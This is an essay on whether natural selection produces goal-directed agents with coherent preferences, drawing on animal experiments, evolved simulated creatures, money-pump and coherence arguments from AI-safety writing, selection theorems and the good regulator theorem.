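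Recordings from monkeys fit this idea. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, that responded to whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred. When the monkey liked A best, then B, then C, the neurons responded to B when the alternative was C, but much less when it was A. Robson and Robalino argue from neural evidence that utility is a real quantity in the brain that drives choices. If they are right, some animals have internal states that represent value, though this value is relative to what is on offer and does not measure fitness.

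### What experiments on rats and spiders found

Dickinson's devaluation test, which checks whether a rat keeps working for food it has come to dislike, is the best evidence that a rat can act on a represented goal. In a 1981 version by Christopher Adams and Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without pressing for it. After the rats ate one of the two kinds, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

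Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had earned by pressing a lever later pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike pellets they had been given free. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because pressing then produced nothing. Those that pressed less must have combined what they remembered about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. That dislike wouldn't have changed a simple reflex linking the sight of the lever to pressing.

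In 1982, Adams found that this depends on training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Extra practice doesn't produce habits in every design, and rats that choose between two actions with different rewards often remain sensitive to the change. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect from the cost-benefit model. When the same action has been rewarded hundreds of times, checking whether the goal is still worth pursuing adds little and takes some effort each time. The same movement by the same animal can therefore start out goal-directed and later become a habit.

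Okasha follows the psychologist Louise Barrett in explaining how *Portia* spiders find their way on detours by the rule of thumb about horizontal lines. But this rule seems unable to explain the results of an experiment that Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported in 2016 on 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider, including *Portia*.

Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, only one containing prey. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and the only dry routes were two roundabout walkways, one to each box. Once the spider climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

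Cross and Jackson took this as evidence of representation. The spiders must at least have remembered something about the prey's location once it was out of sight, though perhaps only which walkway to take. They could combine a remembered direction with a rule for following edges, so Barrett may be right about how the spiders steer but wrong that they plan nothing.

### Creatures evolved in a computer

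Researchers who simulate evolution can inspect the inner workings of every ancestor, which fossils don't record. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved controllers for simple virtual creatures that had to get through a maze of walls, each with one door. In each doorway, a signal indicated whether the next door was to the right. The signal stopped when the creature left the doorway, so only a creature that could remember it could benefit from it.

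Each creature had six sensors, two outputs for movement and four internal bits, which evolution could connect in any way. Edlund and colleagues ran 64 separate experiments, each evolving a population of 300 from random genomes for 50,000 generations. No creature could exceed 70% of the maximum score without using the signal, and using it required at least one bit of memory. Only some lineages passed this level.

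The best lineage began to use memory around generation 15,000. One internal bit stored the signal until the creature reached the next wall, and the stored value determined which way it turned. This lineage reached 88% of the maximum score, while a hand-written controller reached 93%. Another lineage reached 74% by expecting the next door to be on the left unless the signal indicated otherwise. Both lineages also did well in mazes they had never encountered, so they had evolved a way of navigating and not just a fixed sequence of moves.

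Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, tested more directly whether selection produces internal representations. Their creature moved along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid while blocks fell diagonally towards it, and it had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle, so one glance usually couldn't tell it how big a block was, and it had to compare glances at different times. To measure representation, they used

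$$R=I(E;M\mid S)$$

where E is the state of the world, M the creature's internal states and S its sensors. R is the information that the internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors are registering at that moment. A camera scores zero because its contents depend only on what it is sensing.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs of each. In networks of logic gates, both R and fitness rose, and the two were correlated at the end of the runs (0.55). In 18 runs, these networks made all 80 test decisions correctly. Artificial neural networks, which combined weighted inputs, did worse. The best made 77 correct decisions, and R had no significant correlation with fitness (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories were harder to form in these networks. If so, whether a representation evolves depends on how easily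 the available parts can form one, as well as on what the task requires.

Other experiments suggest that a task can set a minimum for internal complexity. Joshi, Tononi and Koch also evolved maze-runners, and found that the minimum complexity of their networks rose with fitness (*The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, 2013). In the falling-block task, Albantakis and Tononi found that creatures evolved more complex networks when the blocks required more memory (*Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, 2015). The complexity needed depends on how demanding the task is relative to what the creature can sense (*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*). Better sensors can make memory unnecessary. There are also proofs that good performance across enough tasks requires an internal model,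 but these simulations show only what evolved in a few small worlds.

None of these creatures needed to represent a goal. Marstaller and colleagues measured the creatures' information about the block's size, position and direction. The preference for small blocks was built into the wiring, and because small blocks were always the ones to catch, a creature would have gained nothing from storing that preference in a form it could change. If the experimenters had switched to rewarding large blocks, each creature would have kept catching small ones, and only its descendants could have evolved to do otherwise. A simulation would probably select for represented goals only if what was worth pursuing changed within a creature's lifetime, as it does for a rat when it becomes hungry or ill.

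### When selection removes machinery

Selection can also make things simpler, as Spiegelman's group showed in 1967 with RNA from a virus that infects bacteria. They supplied the copying enzyme and raw materials, then repeatedly moved samples to fresh tubes, timing the transfers to favour the molecules that finished copying first. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It could no longer make viruses, but it didn't need to in order to be copied in the tube. In terms of the model, the extra sequence slowed copying and had no benefit.

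Bacteria that live inside insects have lost a lot of DNA too. *Buchnera*, which lives in the cells of aphids and makes nutrients for them, has a genome of about 640,000 letters, compared with about 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. It has lost most of the genes that regulate other genes in response to conditions. This is the reverse of the pattern in Lyon's evidence, since the inside of an aphid cell is stable and there is little to respond to.

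But *Buchnera* is poor evidence that selection favoured the losses. Each aphid passes only a small number of the bacteria to its offspring, and in such small populations harmful deletions can spread by chance. *Pelagibacter*, a free-living bacterium of the open ocean, is better evidence. Its populations are enormous, so chance has much less effect, yet its genome has only about 1.3 million letters and few regulatory genes. Copying less DNA probably saves nutrients that are scarce in the open sea.

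Some animals have also lost machinery for behaviour. A sea squirt larva swims with the help of a small brain, then attaches itself to a surface and breaks down much of its nervous system. Myxozoans, parasites related to jellyfish, have no nerve cells at all. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. When a host does the moving and searching for a parasite, the benefit of flexible behaviour may not justify the energy that nerve tissue uses.

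Losses like these undermine the idea that evolution has a general tendency towards agency. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1996 that life's maximum complexity could have increased without any such tendency. Life began near the minimum possible complexity, so lineages that changed at random could gain much more complexity than they could lose. His argument explains why some complex organisms would appear, but selection is still needed to explain why a rat's control system works so well.

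### How many times goal-seeking arose

If a single ancestor evolved goal-seeking and had many descendants, agents could be common even though selection rarely produces them. The number of independent origins is therefore better evidence of how often selection produces agents than the number of species is. The number of origins depends on how strictly one defines agency.

The ability to climb a chemical gradient probably evolved at least twice. Bacteria compare the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago, while slime-mould amoebae and white blood cells use different proteins from bacteria and compare the concentrations at each end of the cell. This independent evolution suggests that selection readily produces this kind of control where chemical gradients are a good guide to food or prey.

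Animals with good eyes, fast movement and the ability to handle objects are rarer. In 2013, the philosopher Michael Trestman found such bodies in only three of the roughly 35 animal phyla, or major groups: arthropods, molluscs and the phylum that includes vertebrates. Among molluscs, only octopuses and their relatives qualify. Clams are also molluscs but have almost no brain. The last common ancestor of the three phyla lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. The complex brains of octopuses, bees and rats therefore most likely evolved separately, although they may have evolved from some of the same parts.

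Three origins is a small number, and there is no agreed count of failures to compare it with. Multicellular life has evolved at least 25 times, including in plants, fungi and several kinds of seaweed, but nervous systems evolved only once or twice, and only in animals. Fast, flexible behaviour may have given little advantage to organisms that make their food using sunlight, as plants do, or grow through their food, as fungi do. Or these organisms may have lacked the necessary starting materials, such as cells that could contract. The cost-benefit model addresses only the first explanation.

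A more recent comparison is between birds and mammals, whose last common ancestor lived around 320 million years ago. Okasha describes studies of scrub jays, members of the crow family that hide food for later. The jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and prefer places that others can't see. The researchers concluded that the jays have beliefs and desires. Even if this is right, it isn't clear that beliefs and desires evolved separately in birds and mammals, because the shared ancestor may already have been able to act on simple goals. The more elaborate skills of crows and apes are better candidates for separate evolution.

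Most species with brains inherited them. The roughly one million described species of insect got theirs from a common ancestor, so counting species would count one origin a million times. But insects could have lost their brains, as myxozoans lost their nerve cells, and nearly all have kept them. This suggests that the benefits of flexible behaviour have continued to outweigh its drawbacks in a very wide range of habitats. It is weaker evidence than a million separate origins would be, because an animal whose muscles all depend on nerves cannot easily do without them.

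## Whether selection removes inconsistent preferences

An animal that pursues goals has to choose between them, and its choices may be inconsistent. Preferences are coherent if they fit a single ranking of outcomes, so that no sequence of trades brings a sure loss. Robson's count of entries gave one reason to expect coherence, since an animal that stores a value for each food can only represent a consistent ranking. The better-known argument is that incoherent animals waste resources and so lose to coherent ones.

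### What a cycle costs

The standard illustration is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A creature with these preferences will swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. If it pays 1 unit for each swap, it ends up with A again, 3 units poorer, and its preferences give it no reason to stop there.

Philosophers use the pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, but whether selection removes them also depends on how often the creature meets a cycle. If it meets an average of 0.01 cycles per lifetime, it loses an average of 0.03 units. A change to its brain that made its preferences consistent but used up 0.1 units would leave it worse off, so selection would act against the change. Selection would favor the change only if the creature met more than one cycle every 30 lifetimes on average.

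Even a repair with no drawbacks might not spread. Suppose the creature gathers 1,000 units in its lifetime and has offspring in proportion to that total. The loss of 0.03 units lowers its fitness by 0.003%. By a common rule of thumb, selection on an advantage this small outweighs chance only in populations with more than about 17,000 breeding members.

A money pump also needs a trading partner, and few animals trade. An animal with cyclic preferences would more often lose by taking the worse of two options. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10.2, 10.1 and 10. The animal chooses correctly between A and B and between B and C, but it takes C over A and loses 0.2. If the three pairs turn up equally often, it loses about 0.07 per choice on average, or less than 1%. The loss grows with the differences in value, so selection should remove cycles that cause large losses much faster than those that cause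 small losses, and it may never remove the ones that cause the smallest.

### The case for a real pressure

*Agency and Coherence*, an openly speculative post, describes how selection could produce consistency in creatures without preferences. It imagines replicators with random reflexes that each turn one situation into another. In most replicators, some reflexes undo the work of others. The few without such conflicts reach certain situations more reliably, and selection favours them if one of those situations raises fitness. The post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that training can remove the habit of trading five apples for two oranges on Monday and trading the oranges for four apples on Tuesday. This can happen without any part of the system checking all its choices against each other.

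The post adds that the pressure increases once some creatures are coherent, because coherent rivals can deliberately set traps that inanimate surroundings produce only by accident. If rivals put our creature through ten cycles in its lifetime, it loses 30 units, far more than the 0.1 it would lose by making the repair.

But exploiters need enough victims. Suppose an exploiter gains 3 units from each inconsistent creature and uses 0.3 units to approach any creature. Exploiters then come out ahead only while more than a tenth of the creatures are inconsistent. Once inconsistent creatures are rarer than that, exploiters do better by leaving creatures alone. The expected loss from inconsistency then falls back to 0.03, which is less than the 0.1 needed for the repair. Inconsistency would therefore become uncommon but not disappear.

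Many exploiters in nature don't need a cycle in their victims' preferences. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick because it begs like a whole brood of their own young. A warbler with consistent preferences could still be fooled, because it judges its offspring's hunger by their begging, which the cuckoo chick can mimic.

Coherence may also take time. A commenter on the post compares a coherent agent that needs 1 unit of time per step with one that needs 0.99 but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. In a task of up to 68 steps, the second agent will more likely than not make no mistakes and finish first. If a mistake wastes one step, the two agents take equally long on average, whatever the length of the task. If a mistake means starting again, the coherent agent takes less time on average in any task of more than one step, even though it usually finishes second in tasks of up to 68 steps.

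Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a more general case, mainly about advanced AI. An incoherent agent may notice the problem and reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents may make them more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one.

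An observer could insist that the assistant wanted this sequence, just as someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't been money-pumped. Grace answers that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has, not just the ones an observer can attribute to it. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

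This is a good answer for people, who can notice that they are in conflict. It applies less well to natural selection, which cannot act on an internal conflict that doesn't affect survival or reproduction. Grace also acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet they still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes only that there is some pressure, and only on systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

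### What the theorems leave out

Shah's objection centres on that last condition. A robot that twitches at random has no preferences in the ordinary sense, so nobody can exploit them, yet we can always invent a utility function that its twitches maximise. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but that coherence arguments aren't among them.

Selection gives us a reason to expect little waste in organisms, because a creature that burns energy by running in circles will tend to leave fewer descendants, even if running in circles is what it most wants. But it doesn't follow that the creature ranks outcomes at all. A cactus can't be money-pumped either, because it has no preferences to exploit.

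The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the mathematical premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems show the following: unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose a "dominated" strategy, one that is worse than an alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none says this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent can be represented in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

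- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

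The theorem isn't about losses. Money pumps are meant to show that violating the axioms leads to losses, but Thornley argues that they fail to show this for completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a gap in her preferences, which completeness forbids.

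Someone could try to use this gap to money-pump her. She swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album, which she likes no less than the egg.

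Thornley proves that such a policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Few animals could meet all these conditions, but in a simple case like this one, remembering the rejected option is enough. Selection could therefore stop the loss by improving memory, without filling the gap.

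In reply, Shah offered a small theorem about an agent that has a fixed price for moving from any state of the world to any other. If the agent can never lose money on a round trip, and it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2 and from 2 to 3, then it would have to be paid to move from 3 to 1. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles, which is weaker than the full transitivity axiom. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent always has a price. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as a coherence theorem.

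### Subagents

The researcher John Wentworth developed a different account of gaps in *Why Subagents?* (2019), which treats an agent as a committee that changes course only if no member objects. Suppose an animal has one drive for food and another for safety, and each can veto a move. The places it might live score as follows:

| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 4 | 1 |
| Thicket | 1 | 4 |
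| Orchard | 5 | 2 |

The food drive blocks a move from the meadow to the thicket, and the safety drive blocks a move back. The animal therefore stays wherever it is, and no single ranking of the two places describes its behavior. Nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a move that lowers its food or safety score. Wentworth argues that a set of drives that can each block a move can represent any consistent preferences, whether or not those preferences rank every pair of options, if there are enough drives.

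However, the veto can also keep the animal from somewhere better. Suppose it can reach the orchard from the meadow only through the thicket. The food drive vetoes the thicket, so the animal never sets out, although the orchard is better than the meadow for both food and safety. Wentworth returned to this problem in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that the members would gain by making agreements. Here the food drive would accept the thicket in exchange for the safety drive's consent to the orchard. With enough agreements, the committee's preferences no longer have gaps, and it acts as a single maximiser.

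Thornley replied, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, that this argument considers only one rule for handling gaps, a veto applied only to the next move. He seems right. An animal that could plan the whole journey would reject the meadow because the orchard is better in both respects, without having to decide between the orchard and the thicket.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates two standards. An agent meets the weak standard if nobody can money-pump it, and the strong one if it also never passes up a certain gain. The character who speaks for Wentworth expects many real systems to meet the weak standard and far fewer to meet the strong one. This seems plausible for animals too, since refusing a bad move takes much less foresight than accepting a temporary setback for a later gain.

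Wentworth concedes that dominance results aren't directly about selection. They show that a better strategy exists, which we expect selection to favour if all else is equal. But Wentworth (2021) notes in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* that natural selection can reach a good design only if similar designs also work reasonably well. If every small step towards consistent preferences makes an animal worse off, its lineage may keep a dominated strategy indefinitely.

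### Sober's test

In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober examined a rule of thumb many biologists use. To predict which trait will evolve, they ask which one a rational individual would choose if it wanted to maximise its own fitness. The test works well for running speed in zebras, since a zebra that wanted to survive would choose to be fast, and selection favours fast zebras.

It doesn't work for sickle cells, because everyone in a malarial region would choose to have one copy of the sickle allele, and inheritance makes that impossible. It also gives the wrong answer for Robson's squirrels. A squirrel that wanted to survive would always prepare for a short winter, which raises its chance of survival from 0.5 to about 0.74. But a lineage of such squirrels dies out in the first long winter, so selection favours a mixture.

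Sober's own main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a fitness-seeking deliberator would defect. Defection does take over when animals meet at random, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1994 that the result can change when they don't. Suppose an animal is certain to meet its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a fraction x cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, the average numbers of offspring are

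$$w_C=3\,[\,r+(1-r)x\,],\qquad w_D=1+4(1-r)x$$

If r is 0.6 and half the animals cooperate, cooperators have 2.4 offspring and defectors 1.8. When r is above one half, cooperators do better however common they are. Such correlation can arise when relatives stay near where they were born. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even though it is a dominated strategy, meaning that any single cooperator would have more offspring if it defected and its partner acted as before.

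Whether Sober's test fails here depends on what counts as rational. Skyrms pointed out that selection with correlated encounters matches Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which weighs each outcome by how probable it is given the act, whether or not the act causes it. Someone following this theory would take their own cooperation as evidence that their partner is cooperative, and would cooperate. Most decision theorists think it is a mistake to choose an act for what it indicates about something one can't influence. On either view, we can't infer that selection will eliminate a strategy just because it is dominated. But Skyrms's result gives no reason to think that selection would preserve cyclic preferences, since a cooperator can rank all its options consistently.

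### Jays and slime moulds

Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem for the idea that animals maximise something, because an animal with such preferences can't rank its options and so has nothing to maximise. Wilson reports that Okasha lists intransitive choice among six cases where adaptation and rationality seem to diverge, and responds to each. Experiments have found some inconsistency in animals' choices, but not a complete lack of consistency.

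In 2001 Thomas Waite offered gray jays, which store food, a choice between raisins at different depths in a tunnel. A was one raisin 28 cm inside, B was two raisins at 42 cm and C was three at 56 cm. The birds preferred A to B and B to C, but none preferred A to C. A bird would choose this way if it went for the nearer food unless the difference in raisins was large, so that one extra raisin wouldn't draw it deeper but two might.

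These choices break transitivity, but they don't necessarily form a full cycle. A jay might be indifferent between A and C, and could then avoid a money pump by declining to swap A for C. The experiment also didn't measure how much the inconsistency harms jays in the wild, so we can't conclude from it whether there has been much selection against the inconsistency.

In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that has no brain and avoids light. Its preferences were transitive. But when offered food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and food with 5% oatmeal under a light, the slime moulds chose each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third food, with 1% oatmeal in the dark, about 80% chose the 3% food. The third food was clearly worse than the 3% food, so adding it should have made no difference if the slime moulds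 ranked the foods in a fixed order.

An animal that judges options by comparing them with each other, instead of giving each a fixed value, is open to this kind of effect. But the slime mould's mistake probably did it little harm, because its original choices suggest that it found the first two foods about equally good.

Preferences can also be almost fully consistent when the choice matters for reproduction. In 2017 Devin Arbuthnott and colleagues reported that male fruit flies choosing among females from different inbred lines ranked the lines in a consistent order and tended to prefer the more fertile females.

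### Irrational choices from optimal foraging

Some preferences that seem inconsistent may do an animal no harm. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity, and can change its choice when an option it doesn't take becomes available. In their model, a food that is present now may soon disappear and a better one may soon return, so the best choice depends on what else is around.

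A simplified case shows how this can produce a cycle. A bird has ten minutes to feed, gets 1 unit of food for each minute it spends eating, and can finish anything it has started. Each food disappears after a certain time unless the bird has begun to eat it:

| Food | Minutes to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 minute |
| B | 2 | 5 minutes |
| C | 6 | 3 minutes |

1. Given A and B, the bird should start with A. B will still be there afterwards, so it gets 6 units. If it started with B, it would lose A and get only 2.
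2. Given B and C, it should start with B and then eat C, for 8 units. If it started with C, it would lose B and get 6.
3. Given A and C, it can eat only one of them, because the other disappears in the meantime. It should take C, which gives 6 units instead of 4.

An observer who recorded only the first choices would conclude that the bird prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The bird also seems to respond to an irrelevant option. Given A and B, it takes A, but if C is also available, it should take B first and then C, for 8 units. A rival with a fixed ranking of A, B and C would get less food in at least one of the three pairs, so selection would favour the bird that looks inconsistent.

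The contradiction disappears if the options are ranked by the total food each choice leads to, because the bird takes the larger total in every case. Nor can the bird be led through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off, because "A with B still to come" and "A while C disappears" are different outcomes, even though both begin with the same bite.

Any inconsistency can be removed by redescribing the outcomes far enough, as with the assistant that supposedly wanted its exact sequence of gym deals. To keep the claim testable, a biologist has to choose in advance the quantity the bird is supposed to maximize. Suppose it is total food. If an experimenter removed whatever the bird didn't choose first, the bird would get the most food by choosing C over A, A over B and C over B, which fits a single ranking. A bird that still chose in a cycle would lose food in the experiment, though it might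 be following a rule that works in the wild, where food comes and goes.

The ranking may also need to include the animal's condition. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2004 that adding an inferior option could change what starlings chose, but only when the birds' energy reserves differed between the situations compared. A bird with consistent preferences can value seeds differently when it is hungry than when it is full.

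Wentworth points out that coherence theorems assign values only to outcomes an agent can bet on, although economists and AI researchers often apply them to entire states of the world. He considers what utility function an *E. coli* bacterium would have, and warns that some answers would make it trivially true that the bacterium maximises utility. A swimming bacterium effectively bets on the concentration of sugar a moment from now. Its behaviour can reveal a consistent preference for more sugar, but not a ranking of outcomes it cannot affect.

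## What structure good performance requires inside a system

Coherence is a property of a system's choices, and almost any internal structure can produce coherent choices. A bird that always gets the largest total amount of food might add up the totals, or it might follow three fixed rules, one for each pair of foods. Selection for good choices therefore leads to a system like the traveller, who has a destination in mind, only if choosing well requires a particular kind of internal structure.

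In 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme to find "selection theorems", results about what properties systems must have if they do well, or are selected, in a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of the programme, explains that the selection need not be biological, since a developer who keeps some designs and scraps others also selects. It gives the example of two mopping robots. One treats whatever its camera shows as the state of the room, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it starts cleaning as if it were there. The other remembers where it was and moves to get a better view. A developer who keeps only robots that pass such tests will end up with robots that store something about the room beyond the current image. A selection theorem would state what information a robot must store to pass a given set of tests.

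The programme includes coherence theorems, which are about how a system ranks outcomes. Other theorems are about what a system must know about the world, and for these the case that good performance requires structure inside the system is stronger.

### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

The main question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In other words, must a system that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes have parts that work like an agent's? *Agent structure problem*, a short account by the research group Dovetail, traces this question to a 2019 post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

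Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) names three parts of an agent's structure. A world model updates as observations come in, a planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values determines which result to aim for. This structure is more than an internal representation of a goal, which even a thermostat might have.

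The standard test case is a giant lookup table that lists every possible sequence of observations and the action to take after each. Such a table could exist for any system that does well. It would behave exactly as the original system does but have no world model, planner or values, so behaviour alone can't imply structure.

However, such a table would be enormous. Suppose a walker on a grid senses only whether each of the four neighbouring cells is blocked, which gives 16 possible observations. A table based only on the latest observation needs 16 rows, but one based on the whole history needs 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, rows for the tenth step alone. At 2 bits per move, that is about 350 times the information in the human genome. No genome could specify this table, so an animal that behaves equally well must produce the same behaviour in a more compact way. Researchers in this programme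 hope to show that these more compact ways look like agents.

Altair's formalism expresses this hope as a limit:

1. Take a broad class of environments and a class of policies, where a policy is anything that takes in observations and puts out actions.
2. Run every policy in every environment for some length of time.
3. Keep the policies that come close enough to ideal performance and whose descriptions are short enough.
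4. Find the least agent structure that any remaining policy has, on a scale where an ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0.

The hoped-for theorem is that this minimum approaches 1 as the runs get longer, the required performance gets closer to ideal, and the size limit gets tighter. The limit must still be large enough to allow an actual agent; otherwise no policy that performs well would satisfy it.

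Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure. The class of environments also has to be diverse, because otherwise a tiny rule can succeed every time with nothing resembling an agent inside. In a maze without loops, for example, "keep to the left wall" always leads to the end. A diverse class is also another way to exclude lookup tables, since a finite table will fail in some environment it has no row for.

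Some candidate counterexamples are physical. A comment on Wentworth's 2022 post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a pathogen released into a large population. It steers people towards coughing, though a virus plans nothing. The commenter noted that one might reply that a planner must have built the pathogen. The same reply applies to the lookup table, since something had to work out all its entries. But the reply is weak when selection produced the system. Selection produced the bacterium's response to sugar without any planning, and it can do the same wherever a short list of responses is enough. The agent structure problem is therefore mainly about tasks that no short list can handle.

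Dovetail's interest in the problem comes from AI safety. If reliable performance doesn't require agent structure, it may be possible to build useful systems that are less dangerous than agents.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim that performance requires a model is much older than the programme. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a brain must form models of its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival. They thought this could be the basis of a "theoretical neurology".

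In their set-up, a regulator and a system jointly determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the regulator consists of variables in the hunter's brain, the system includes the flight of the bird and the behaviour of the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_{z}p(z)\log p(z)$$

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and an optimal regulator makes it as low as possible. The proof has three steps:

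1. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂.
2. It could shift probability towards whichever of the two is more common overall. This would make the outcomes more predictable and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state.
3. Several actions may lead to this outcome, but choosing among them at random serves no purpose. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

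The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a "model". They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) identifies two main problems with the theorem. Its definition of a model is so weak that a regulator counts as a model even if it only copies the system's state to its output. Its proof also assumes that the regulator already observes the system's state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Entropy is also a flawed measure of success, since a heater that keeps a room at exactly 45°C is as good a regulator as one that keeps it at 20°C. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

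Researchers in artificial life have also built many creatures that perform tasks without any apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a replacement theorem that covers these creatures too. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief. For instance, if a thermostat's heater is on only while the room is between 19°C and 21°C, "on" can stand for the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always update consistently with what the agent does and senses.

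This theorem holds for every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They conclude that a model belongs partly to the observer, who decides what counts as the agent and what it is trying to do. The theorem makes Dennett's intentional stance precise, but because it applies even to doorstops, it can't explain why selection would produce brains.

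### The internal model principle

A result in control theory is harder to satisfy trivially. It concerns controllers that respond to errors, such as thermostats. Conant and Ashby considered such control primitive because an error has to occur before the controller can respond. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but cold air on its skin triggers the same response before the blood has cooled.

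An error-driven controller can still eventually remove an error if it has the right internal part. Under the internal model principle, as Sontag states it in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, the system must contain a subsystem that can generate all the disturbances the system has to cope with.

Suppose a draught lowers a room's temperature by 3 degrees and a heater raises it by u degrees, so the room is 3 − u degrees too cold. If the heater's output is always twice the current error, the room settles at 1 degree too cold, with u = 2. The error can't disappear, because the heater would then switch off. Suppose instead that u is a setting, and the heater adds half the current error to it each minute. If the setting starts at zero, the error falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75 and on towards zero, while the setting approaches 3, the size of the draught's effect.

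The setting is the internal model here. When there is no error, it stays constant like the draught, so it can reproduce any constant disturbance. If the draught rose and fell in a regular wave, the setting would always lag behind it, and the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period to remove the error completely.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the principle for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Their main assumption is that regulation must keep working when the controlled system changes slightly, which excludes controllers that work only when tuned exactly. Living things often face this requirement, since cells vary in size, temperature and the amount of each protein they contain. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues argued that *E. coli* contains a loop like the heater's. When the concentration of an attractant changes suddenly, the bacterium's tumbling rate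 returns to its previous level, whatever the new concentration is.

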